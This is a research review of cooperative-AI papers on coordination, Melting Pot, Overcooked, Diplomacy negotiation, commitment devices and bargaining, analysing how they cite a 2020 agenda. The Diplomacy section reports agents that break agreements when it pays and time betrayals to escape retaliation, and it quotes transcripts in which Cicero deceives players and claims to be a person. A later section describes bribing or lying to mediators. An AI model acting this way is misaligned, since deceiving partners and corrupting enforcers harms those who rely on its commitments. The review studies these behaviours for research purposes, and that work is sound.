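Papers in the understanding cluster that cite the 2020 agenda cover how agents predict one another's actions and beliefs, while those in the communication cluster cover how agents share information, negotiate and stay honest. Shashank Reddy Chirra, a PhD fellow of the Cooperative AI Foundation, co-wrote one of the newest citing papers, which is in the understanding cluster. The papers discussed here are not a random sample of either cluster, and none is mainly about emergent communication, the study of signalling systems that machines invent for themselves.

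### Coordinating with a stranger

In zero-shot coordination, agents that different people developed separately have to work together the first time they meet. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents based on language models can do this. Their simplest game, Cat & Dog, comes from a 2021 paper. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and sees only a light bulb, which Alice can switch on or leave off. They share one score.

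| What Alice does | What Bob does | Shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall (cost 5) | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses right | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Quits | 0.5 |

If Alice and Bob had agreed on a code, they could score 10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and Alice doesn't know which one Bob has in mind. Let *p* be the chance that they picked the same code. If Bob acts on the signal, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. This beats the safe 5 only if *p* is above 75%. Strangers have no reason to expect their codes to match that often, so Alice should remove the wall.

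Several models signalled anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast and two others consistently switched on the light whichever animal they saw, which gave Bob no information about the animal. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on means cat" and therefore did well when paired with itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, argued that "on means dog" was the natural reading. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases. This fell to about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself, and it too began switching on the light for both animals. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy.

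GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. One of these games recreates a 2024 video of two Waymo cars that kept yielding to each other, using a narrow tunnel where one player has to give way. Newer models show no clear trend. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a few written principles and put them in their agents' prompts. One version is an instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Agents given this instruction consistently removed the wall, and failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The instruction also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention as they played.

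The paper's first sentence cites the agenda and three other works for the claim that agents now work in settings that "require robust coordination". The citation is motivational, because another work arguing for cooperation could replace the agenda. The experiments, however, address two entries on the agenda's list: predicting another agent's strategy, and recursive beliefs, since Alice has to consider what Bob will think she means. The paper takes its definition of the problem from a 2020 paper by Hengyuan Hu and co-authors, not from the agenda.

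### Melting Pot as a research instrument

The 2020 agenda also called for environments for measuring cooperative skills. DeepMind's Melting Pot is probably the most direct response. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each test combines a game world with a "background population" of agents the designers have already trained. Researchers can train their own agents in the game world for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background population only in the test. The first release had 21 game worlds and about 85 tests.

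Some tests have no background population and fill every place with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. These tests reveal agents that do well only because others in their group do a different job.

In the first results, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did worse on average with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise only their own. The group-reward agents had trained only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, where some agents have to stop picking berries and clean the river so that more berries can grow, only the group-reward agents did significantly better than chance. The two kinds of agent often did about equally well in training, so training scores alone would not have revealed the group-reward agents' weakness with unfamiliar partners.

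*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests. Its results also show how easily the scores can mislead. On each test, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the game Coins, an agent that acted at random did so badly that all the trained agents seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of its skilled partners' way. The learning method that came last of three in 2021 came first in 2022. The researchers attribute this mainly to a component they added that rescales rewards, so a higher score on Melting Pot can come from better engineering rather than better social skills.

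Both papers cite the agenda once, in nearly identical sentences about a secondary measure, which is whether the newcomers' effects on the background players are fairly shared. They describe measuring this as "perhaps connecting fruitfully to beneficial and cooperative AI research agendas". Neither paper cites the agenda when explaining what the suite is for. This is a passing mention, since the reference could be deleted without changing the sentence.

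The label is correct, but it doesn't show much about how closely the two projects are related. Leibo and Graepel co-wrote both the agenda and the first Melting Pot paper, so they already knew the agenda's recommendations. The second Melting Pot paper largely repeats the first one's citing sentence. An index would count two citing papers, although the decision to cite was probably made only once.

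### Playing with people, 2021 to 2026

None of the agents in the first Melting Pot paper learned to play Melting Pot's cooking games, which were based on the video game Overcooked. Another DeepMind team had more success that year with its own version, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, make soup, and receive the same reward for every dish they deliver. An agent that practises only with copies of itself learns habits that the copies share, and it gets stuck when a person does something else. For example, two cooks who meet face to face can pass each other on either side, as long as they choose matching sides.

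In 2019 Micah Carroll and co-authors had dealt with this by recording people's games, training an agent to imitate them, and using the imitator as a practice partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted to avoid the cost of recording people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. Save every agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. The 96 saved versions differ in both habits and skill.
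2. Stop those agents from learning any further, and train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Since they no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers recruited 114 people online, and each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any of the three alternatives, including agents trained with an imitator. Participants also preferred it as a partner.

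In simulations, the researchers tested how much the less skilled practice partners mattered. The table gives the average number of dishes delivered per game.

| Simulated test partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied, skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is the least surprising, because the agents in the middle column had practised with similar untrained partners. The first row is better evidence, because those agents were trained without human data.

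Strouse and colleagues cite the agenda three times, each for a different purpose. They first cite it in their opening sentence, along with three other works, for the challenge of building agents that "collaborate with novel partners". This narrowly qualifies as a problem citation, because the agenda includes the question of how agents can carry norms over to new partners, and Strouse and colleagues work on a version of that question throughout their paper. Another reader might call the citation motivational, like the one in a similar sentence in the later paper by Hayler and colleagues. But that sentence makes a claim about where agents are already in use, while Strouse and colleagues name the problem they go on to study.

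They also cite the agenda for the claim that researchers have seldom tested strong agents with people, especially outside competitive games. This is an attributed result, although Dafoe and colleagues actually measured how often different fields cite work on conflict. The third citation is a passing mention that recommends the agenda as a broader review. McKee and Hughes co-wrote both papers, so none of the three citations shows that the agenda had reached anyone new.

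Other groups have drawn on Fictitious Co-Play. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which studies teams of people and machines, uses it as a baseline in kitchens with two or three cooks. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses a similar idea, training agents with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, and tests them with 40 people.

The most substantial follow-up is *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), by Zhang, Liang and colleagues from the University of Washington. They count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and point out that almost all of these train and test agents in the same kitchens, whereas a household robot would have to cope with new people and new homes.

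An earlier study by Jha and co-authors had already cast doubt on part of the 2021 argument by Strouse and colleagues that the main difficulty was finding varied partners. Jha's team found that an agent could learn to work well with people by practising only with itself, if it practised in many different kitchens. When they combined varied kitchens with varied partners, standard models did not perform well.

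Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work. They trained a group of agents across many computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which is difficult without anticipating what its partner will do. In a simpler game where players must reach the same goal, agents trained this way scored about twice as much as agents trained by Jha's method when the partners and goal locations were unfamiliar.

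In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agents earned the highest scores, and participants rated them the most adaptable. Both kitchens were new to these agents, while the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in both.

This line of work meets all four conditions for a sustained result. It has a clear finding on a problem the agenda names: practising with partners of varied habits and skill helps an agent work with strangers. Zhang and colleagues used the method and improved on it. Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable, since games lasted 300 steps in 2021 and 200 in 2026, but the improvement can be measured because the 2026 study also tested the older method.

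Independence is the least clear-cut condition. The two papers share no authors, but Strouse and colleagues thank Natasha Jaques, one of the Washington authors, for discussions. Jaques has also held a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Washington group still seems independent enough, because neither connection made it part of the original project, and the grant was for a different subject, negotiation and deception.

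The players in Overcooked share every reward, so the result shows nothing about partners with conflicting interests, a topic Dafoe and colleagues thought researchers were neglecting. The agenda probably deserves little credit for the result, since Strouse and colleagues took their game and main comparison from Carroll's 2019 paper, which they call a key predecessor.

### Negotiation and broken promises

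The first release of Melting Pot did not include language, so it was of little use for studying negotiation. Many researchers instead use the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In each round, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In late 2022, teams at DeepMind and Meta each published prominent results on Diplomacy. The printed reference lists of both articles include the 2021 *Nature* comment but not the 2020 agenda. The omission is more surprising in the DeepMind article, because Bachrach, Graepel and McKee co-wrote both it and the agenda. Neither article therefore counts as citing the agenda, though a study that pooled citations of the comment and the agenda would include both.

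Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) report the DeepMind study in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents exchanged formal proposals about the next move rather than sentences. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated of these won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

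The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to make any more deals with a player who had broken one with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make that player lose. Normally an agent *i* chooses moves that raise its own chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. After player *j* breaks an agreement with it, a sanctioning agent instead maximises

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where α is how much it cares about punishing *j*. The researchers set α to 1, which gives both aims equal weight. When most players were sanctioning agents, those that broke agreements whenever it seemed profitable won less often than the rest.

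Finally, the researchers tuned an agent to choose the best time to break an agreement in a game with six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until the gain was large and the others could do little to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1.0 to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents, depending on the negotiation rules. In one version, the games in which it broke an agreement lasted 101 turns on average, and it broke the agreement around turn 82.

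The agent's record therefore looks almost perfectly honest, but it kept its promises only because other agents would have punished it for breaking them. That threat may not last, since punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, and agents that continued to learn might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues report this problem and suggest adding reputation systems or repeated games.

Later papers cite the study, but citations alone don't show that its result holds up. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations, lists it among earlier studies of deception in games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an assessment of Meta's Diplomacy agent, also cites it. A stronger case would need an independent test of whether sanctions still keep agents honest when, for example, they negotiate in ordinary language or play against people.

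*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiates in ordinary language. Cicero combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, and infers other players' beliefs and intentions. It addresses two topics from "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", inferring private information and negotiating. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%.

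Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of its researchers said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes both claims using transcripts of the games. It describes planned deception, broken deals, and a lie explaining an absence, which implied that Cicero was a person with a girlfriend. Selected transcripts are enough to refute "never", but judging "largely" would require a representative sample of Cicero's messages.

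Cicero also lacked the main incentive for honesty found in the DeepMind study, where the tuned agent kept its promises because breaking one would turn another player against it for the rest of the game. Cicero chose its messages based only on the current turn and did not model how they might affect its relationships later in the game.

Winning is a poor measure of progress on this problem, since a player can win by lying well. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models focus more on who wins than on the conversations. It uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages, then examines how those tactics relate to success. A similar method could track how often agents keep their promises, if people checked enough of the labels.

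### Why progress here is hard to credit

Both clusters belong to fields that were already large before 2020. In 1988, Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described a program that played Diplomacy, and in 2010, Peter Stone and co-authors set out the problem of teamwork without prior coordination. Research on both subjects would almost certainly have continued without the agenda.

Language models make it even harder to give credit. One goal in the agenda was to bring the signalling systems that machines invent closer to human language. Models trained on human writing already use human language, so this problem became less urgent without anyone having to solve it as the agenda described. Companies trained these models for general use rather than in response to the agenda.

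Hayler and colleagues, for example, tested language-model agents on Hint–Guess, a game in which players have to use the relationship between what they see and what they can do. Earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning had difficulty using such relationships. The language-model agents matched human players without any training on the game, though they occasionally made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. A comparison of scores from 2020 and 2026 would show great progress in communication, but little of it would come from papers that cite the agenda.

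The same ability causes new mistakes. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play Cat & Dog, and many of these chose a code by alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some programs paired the words differently, so they misread one another's signals. Alphabetical order also depends on the language of the instructions. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

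A fairer way to score these clusters is to test the same model with and without the proposed method and count only the difference as the method's effect. Hayler and colleagues tested their written principles this way and found that they helped agents that chose one move at a time much more than agents that wrote whole programs. Kramár and colleagues used the same underlying player for their honest, dishonest and sanctioning agents, so differences in playing strength can't explain their results.

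## Citing papers on commitment

DeepMind's Diplomacy agents could break their word, and they kept it mainly because other agents would have punished them for breaking it. Researchers who study commitment try to make promises binding from the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other no longer gains by defecting, which solves the dilemma. In practice, agents still have to find such promises, and someone has to enforce them.

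### Agents that learn to make promises

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, address the first problem. In their "Markov commitment game", each move has three stages:

1. Every agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan.
3. If all accept, the game carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses its action freely.

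In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Accepting a plan of mutual cooperation is safe because the plan lapses if the other player refuses. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the new game, but so is mutual defection, so the agents still have to learn to cooperate.

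Each agent learns what to propose, which plans to accept, and how to act without an agreement. It calculates how a small change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept, and how their acceptance would affect its own reward, whereas many reinforcement learning methods treat the other agents as part of the environment. To do this, it must know or estimate the others' decision rules. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. Because the penalty counts other agents' losses as well as the proposer's, agents trained with it don't learn from self-interest alone, although each can still refuse any plan.

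Zhu and colleagues compared their method with agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts, and agents that could delegate to a mediator. They used the inventors' released code for the contract and mediator methods, and averaged every result over ten runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only their own agents settled on mutual cooperation. Agents with a simple mediator came second, and those with a more elaborate one settled on neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. The independent learners and the agents with contracts ended in mutual defection.

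The second test takes place on a row of squares, with one player at each end. For each step a player takes towards the opponent's end, that player gains 1 point per turn and the opponent loses 2. Each player gets 0 if both stay at their own ends, and −(*N* − 1) per turn if both cross a row of *N* squares. Again, only the agents with the new method learned to stay at their own ends.

In the third game, one player gets 2 and the other gets −1 if they choose different actions, and both get 0 if they choose the same one. The paper calls this game "purely conflicting", but if the players take turns getting the 2, each gets 2 − 1 = 1 over two rounds. The repeated game therefore has mixed motives by the 2020 agenda's definitions. The agents took turns once they could commit to several moves at a time.

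### How a worked example became a verified result

The paper mentions the agenda three times in its main text, each time for a different purpose. The first is a passing mention, a reference attached to the phrase "mixed-motive applications", and the sentence would read the same without it.

The last citation is in the conclusion, which describes the new framework as one that "responds to the open problem in cooperative AI" on commitment. This is a clear problem citation, because the agenda lists conditional commitments and the devices that enforce them, and the experiments cover both. None of the four researchers co-wrote the agenda, but two work at the University of Waterloo, as does Kate Larson, one of the agenda's co-authors.

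The remaining mention wrongly credits the agenda with a finding it doesn't report. Zhu and colleagues write that conditional commitment devices "have been verified to enhance cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", and cite the agenda together with a 2010 paper by Adam Kalai and co-authors, "A commitment folk theorem". The agenda only argues the point with a worked example that uses the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

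This could easily happen because a payoff table with numbers looks a little like data. The other reference did prove something, so "verified" fairly describes half the citation. The word also covers both proof and experiment, so a reader can't tell which is meant. If a later paper repeated the claim and kept only the better-known reference, its only evidence that the research had succeeded would be a proposal to do that research.

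The arithmetic in the agenda is correct, but the example shows only that agents with such a device would have no reason to defect. It doesn't show that they would learn to use it, and the experiments in the same paper suggest that they often wouldn't. In those experiments, agents with contracts still defected, even though the contracts work in theory.

### Contracts that pay for cooperation

The contract method comes from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022). Its contracts let agents choose any action, then move rewards between them afterwards. Suppose a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above must pay the other player a fine *f*. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields −*f* rather than 0, while cooperating yields −1. Against a defector, cooperating yields −3 + *f* rather than −3, while defecting yields −2, since the two fines cancel out. Any fine above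 1, such as the 1.5 in the paper's example, therefore makes cooperating the better choice in both cases.

Christoffersen and colleagues study a setting in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. They prove that, if the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest total reward it could achieve. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Markov commitment games, in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain and leave the others no better off than if they had refused, and the guarantee can fail if more than one agent may propose.

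Their training method first exposes agents to random contracts so that they learn what each is worth, then teaches them which ones to propose and accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents achieved the highest possible total score. The method also did well in more complicated games. In one, an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars loses 100 points every moment, while each car loses only 1, so the ambulance gives the cars points to let it through.

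These results seem to contradict the later comparison, in which the same method failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-crafted set of contracts. In 2022 the researchers had already limited the contract to a fine for defecting, between 0 and 2, and agents only had to agree on the amount. Half of that range solves the dilemma, since any fine above 1 is enough. The games don't explain the difference, because the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the 2022 experiments is the 2025 one with 3 added to every payoff, which changes no one's incentives. Together, the two studies suggest that contracts work well when a person has designed most of the contract.

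Christoffersen and colleagues don't cite the agenda in the 2023 AAMAS version of their paper, although the agenda lists contracts as a possible commitment device. They do discuss a 2020 paper on binding contracts by Edward Hughes and co-authors, including Leibo and Bachrach, which came out before the agenda. Later papers cite Christoffersen and colleagues' work under Haupt's name and the title "Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL", so a citation index may list it as two papers.

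### Mediators that act for those who agree

A mediator makes a conditional promise on the players' behalf. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator and the players together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players delegated about 96% of the time, and when both delegated, the mediator cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

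Larger groups are harder because of free riders. Suppose that three players can each put 1 unit into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If a mediator contributes for any two players who delegate to it, the third can stay out and gain 4/3, so one of them will. The mediator can remove this incentive by contributing with a probability of only 75% when just two players delegate. The outsider then expects to gain 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as by joining.

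Ivanov and colleagues built this reasoning into a "constrained" mediator, which has to make delegating worthwhile for each player as well as raise the total reward. The table shows the average reward in their one-round games, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does.

| Players | No mediator | Simple mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
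| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The constrained mediator reached neither outcome in the 2025 comparison. But that comparison used a two-player game, where no third player can free-ride and the simple version should be enough. A game with at least three players would be a fairer test.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed a mediator that avoids threats. It looks for changes that help some of the delegating players and harm none of them, rather than having them punish players who don't delegate, which tends to hurt everyone.

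### Who enforces the promise?

In all of these experiments, the software enforces the agreement, so agents cannot break it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that this assumption hides serious security problems. Most of these researchers work for organisations that build or invest in blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can also run programs. People already use such programs as commitment devices for large sums of money, and others have found many ways to exploit them.

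Sun and colleagues worry mainly about the mediator. On a blockchain, whoever orders the transactions can see a trade before it goes through and place their own ahead of it. A mediator between AI agents would have a similar advantage, and could also take bribes. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars at a junction, where a mediator signals at random who may drive fast and who must slow down or stop. A driver who follows the signals gets 4.3 points on average, but the best signal is worth 7, so the driver could gain by offering the mediator anything less than 2.7 points for it. Because the signals are supposed to be random, the other driver can't prove cheating from a single one.

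They raise several other objections:

- Agents may lie to the mediator about what they have seen or what they want.
- If the proposer of a contract keeps most of the gain, agents will compete to be the proposer, perhaps by blocking one another's messages.
- A promise to run a certain program is worthless unless others can check which program is running.

Cryptography can help with the last of these, but in 2023 it made running a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower. Watching for violations and punishing them afterwards takes less computation, but it fails when a single violation is profitable enough. The paper mentions a case in which exploiting a commitment cost the victims $20 million.

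The paper offers examples rather than experiments with AI agents, so it can't show how often these attacks would succeed. Blockchains are also an awkward remedy, since many of the paper's examples of abuse come from them. Still, the objections apply directly to the experiments above. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no concept of breaking a contract.

Sun and colleagues cite the agenda twice. They first cite it as motivation, to support the claim that AI coordination and safety are "a necessity". The second citation follows a remark about a research gap "within the domain of cooperative AI" and is probably a passing mention that just identifies the field. If they meant it to show that the gap exists, a 2020 text is poor evidence of what was missing in 2023. In neither passage do they mention that the agenda lists commitment devices as a problem, though their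 whole paper is about such devices.

### The same devices with language models

In the studies so far, researchers built a special kind of agent for each device, which made the devices hard to compare. Language models can read the rules of any game, so *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several devices on the same six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public good game, a game of trust between an investor and a business, and a price war between two sellers. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

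They compared ordinary play with four devices. Under repetition, the same players meet again and again. Under reputation, players change partners but see a record of past behaviour. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposes a mediator or contract, and the players vote on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues first prove that all four devices can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each device can turn that outcome into an equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. For reputation, the proof covers the version with the fuller record. The next table shows that the devices were not equally effective in practice. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers let models that earned more make up a growing share of the population.

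| Device | Six models in equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The word "verified" wrongly implied that the agenda had this evidence. Devices with the same theoretical guarantee scored anywhere from 0.227 to 0.801, which also shows how much a theoretical argument can leave out. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators do well because they make the change in incentives obvious. A reputation system requires a player to interpret a history and guess what it predicts, and a longer history made matters worse.

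Contracts succeeded after the earlier failure. The language models wrote their own contracts, apparently doing the design work that people had done in 2022. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of these contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

However, individual models' scores varied widely around the averages. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Payments between players can enrich one agent at another's expense, even when the group does well.

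The scores after selection are also less reassuring than they look, because selection could only change the shares of the six original models and could not produce a new agent that was better at exploiting the others. The mediators followed their published plans and players always paid what they owed, so the study did not test the security objections. Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular versions of each device, and says work on deceptive opponents and harmful collusion is under way.

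### Do these papers build on one another?

The next table shows which of the papers cite the agenda and one another. It also includes "Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" (2023), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. According to Zhu and colleagues, that paper is about conditional promises between agents that reveal their source code.

| Paper | Cites the 2020 agenda? | Related papers it cites | Tests their methods? |
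|---|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen and colleagues | No | McAleer | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Twice | McAleer, Christoffersen, Ivanov, DiGiovanni | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three times | All of the above, and Sun | Yes, Christoffersen's and Ivanov's |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No, only the *Nature* comment | McAleer, Christoffersen, Ivanov | Only the general ideas, in new versions |

Ivanov and colleagues also discuss the contract paper, which they call concurrent work, so these researchers do read one another's work as well as "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". But only one of the later papers ran its predecessors' code. The newest paper cites neither that one nor the security objections, although the objections are relevant to both of its best devices.

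Formal contracts nevertheless meet the four conditions for a sustained result. Research on them produced a clear finding about a device the agenda names, an independent group tested the method, and a later method did better on the same measure, at least when nobody designed the contracts in advance. The learning method of Zhu and colleagues does not yet meet all four conditions, because no other group has tested it.

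Most of the ideas in this line of work come from older economics and game theory rather than from the agenda, and different papers draw on different parts of that literature. Markov commitment games extend Ludovic Renou's 2009 commitment games and the conditional promises in Kalai's 2010 paper. The mediators come from a 2009 paper by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. The contracts come from economic research on incentives, and Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. Tennenholtz's 2004 program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read each other, matters less here than one might expect. Sun and colleagues discuss it, and Tewolde and colleagues name it as something to test later, but neither the contract paper nor the Markov commitment games paper cites it.

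The 2020 agenda mainly added a list that put reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware side by side as ways to make promises credible. Tewolde and colleagues compared versions of the first three. Their paper may be the closest anyone has come to testing the list as a whole, but it does not cite the agenda. The agenda could plausibly have influenced it indirectly. Tewolde and colleagues cite the 2023 agenda by Conitzer and Oesterheld, which cites the 2020 one, and Conitzer is one of their co-authors. Several of them also had support from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists because of the 2020 agenda. But someone who knew only the older literature could have chosen the same devices.

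## Citing papers on institutions

Reputation, one of the devices that Tewolde and colleagues tested, also belongs to the agenda's institutions cluster, along with norms, bargaining, voting and rules designed by AI. Dafoe and colleagues use the word "institutions" "in an encompassing way", so contracts and mediators would fit too. The papers below are not a random sample. Five of them cite the agenda, and several others work on the same problems without citing it.

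### When both sides are being fair

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study games with several cooperative outcomes, where each player prefers a different one. They call these games bargaining problems. Their simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. The table lists Row's payoff first.

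| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, 5 rather than 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 rather than 1. Tossing a coin that both can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, a standard that goes back to John Nash. A reasonable person could defend any of these. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, the coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard, so the players wouldn't need to argue over which one to use.

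Stastny and colleagues simulated a case in which two companies train negotiating agents separately and the agents first meet after deployment. They used two learning methods. In one, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to cooperate by a given standard of welfare and punishes partners who depart from it. In the other, LOLA, an agent has no explicit standard but accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns.

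They used two games with a single cooperative solution and two bargaining games. One bargaining game was the concert game above, played repeatedly. In the other, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only together, and one of them gains more from it. Each can also collect a "disagreement coin" of their own colour without the other player. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises their combined payoff, but a standard that penalises inequality lets the player who gains less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

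The researchers could not score the agents by one standard of welfare without taking sides. For each standard *w* in the experiment, they therefore calculated

(*w*(pair) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best) − *w*(failure))

which compares the welfare the pair achieved with the welfare if cooperation fails and the best possible welfare. A pair's score is the highest of these values. Two agents that always choose Bach score 1, and so do two that always choose Stravinsky. Two that never match score 0.

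In the games with one cooperative solution, agents trained separately typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones. The next table shows the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the bargaining game with coins.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts total welfare only | Second player accepts less inequality only | Second player accepts either |
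|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 is the failure named in the paper's title. The two players score 0.92 when they swap standards, so the failure depends on who holds which standard, not only on the disagreement. It probably happens because the player who gains less wants compensation and the other sees this as cheating. If the player who gains more is the one worried about inequality, neither asks for anything the other would refuse.

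The proposed remedy is to use agents that accept either standard. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another standard on its list, and if so, it chooses again from the list. Making only the second player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making only the first flexible raised it to 0.91. The remedy fails if the two lists have nothing in common. Flexibility can also lower an agent's payoff. A flexible Row gets 2 instead of 4 when it meets a Column that insists on Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can cope better with other standards beyond a certain point only by becoming exploitable.

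The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators seldom do. The researchers also discarded some runs, including those in which agents trained for total welfare had learned the equal outcome in the concert game instead. That was reasonable because they wanted to test known disagreements, but the results therefore can't show how often such disagreements would arise in ordinary training.

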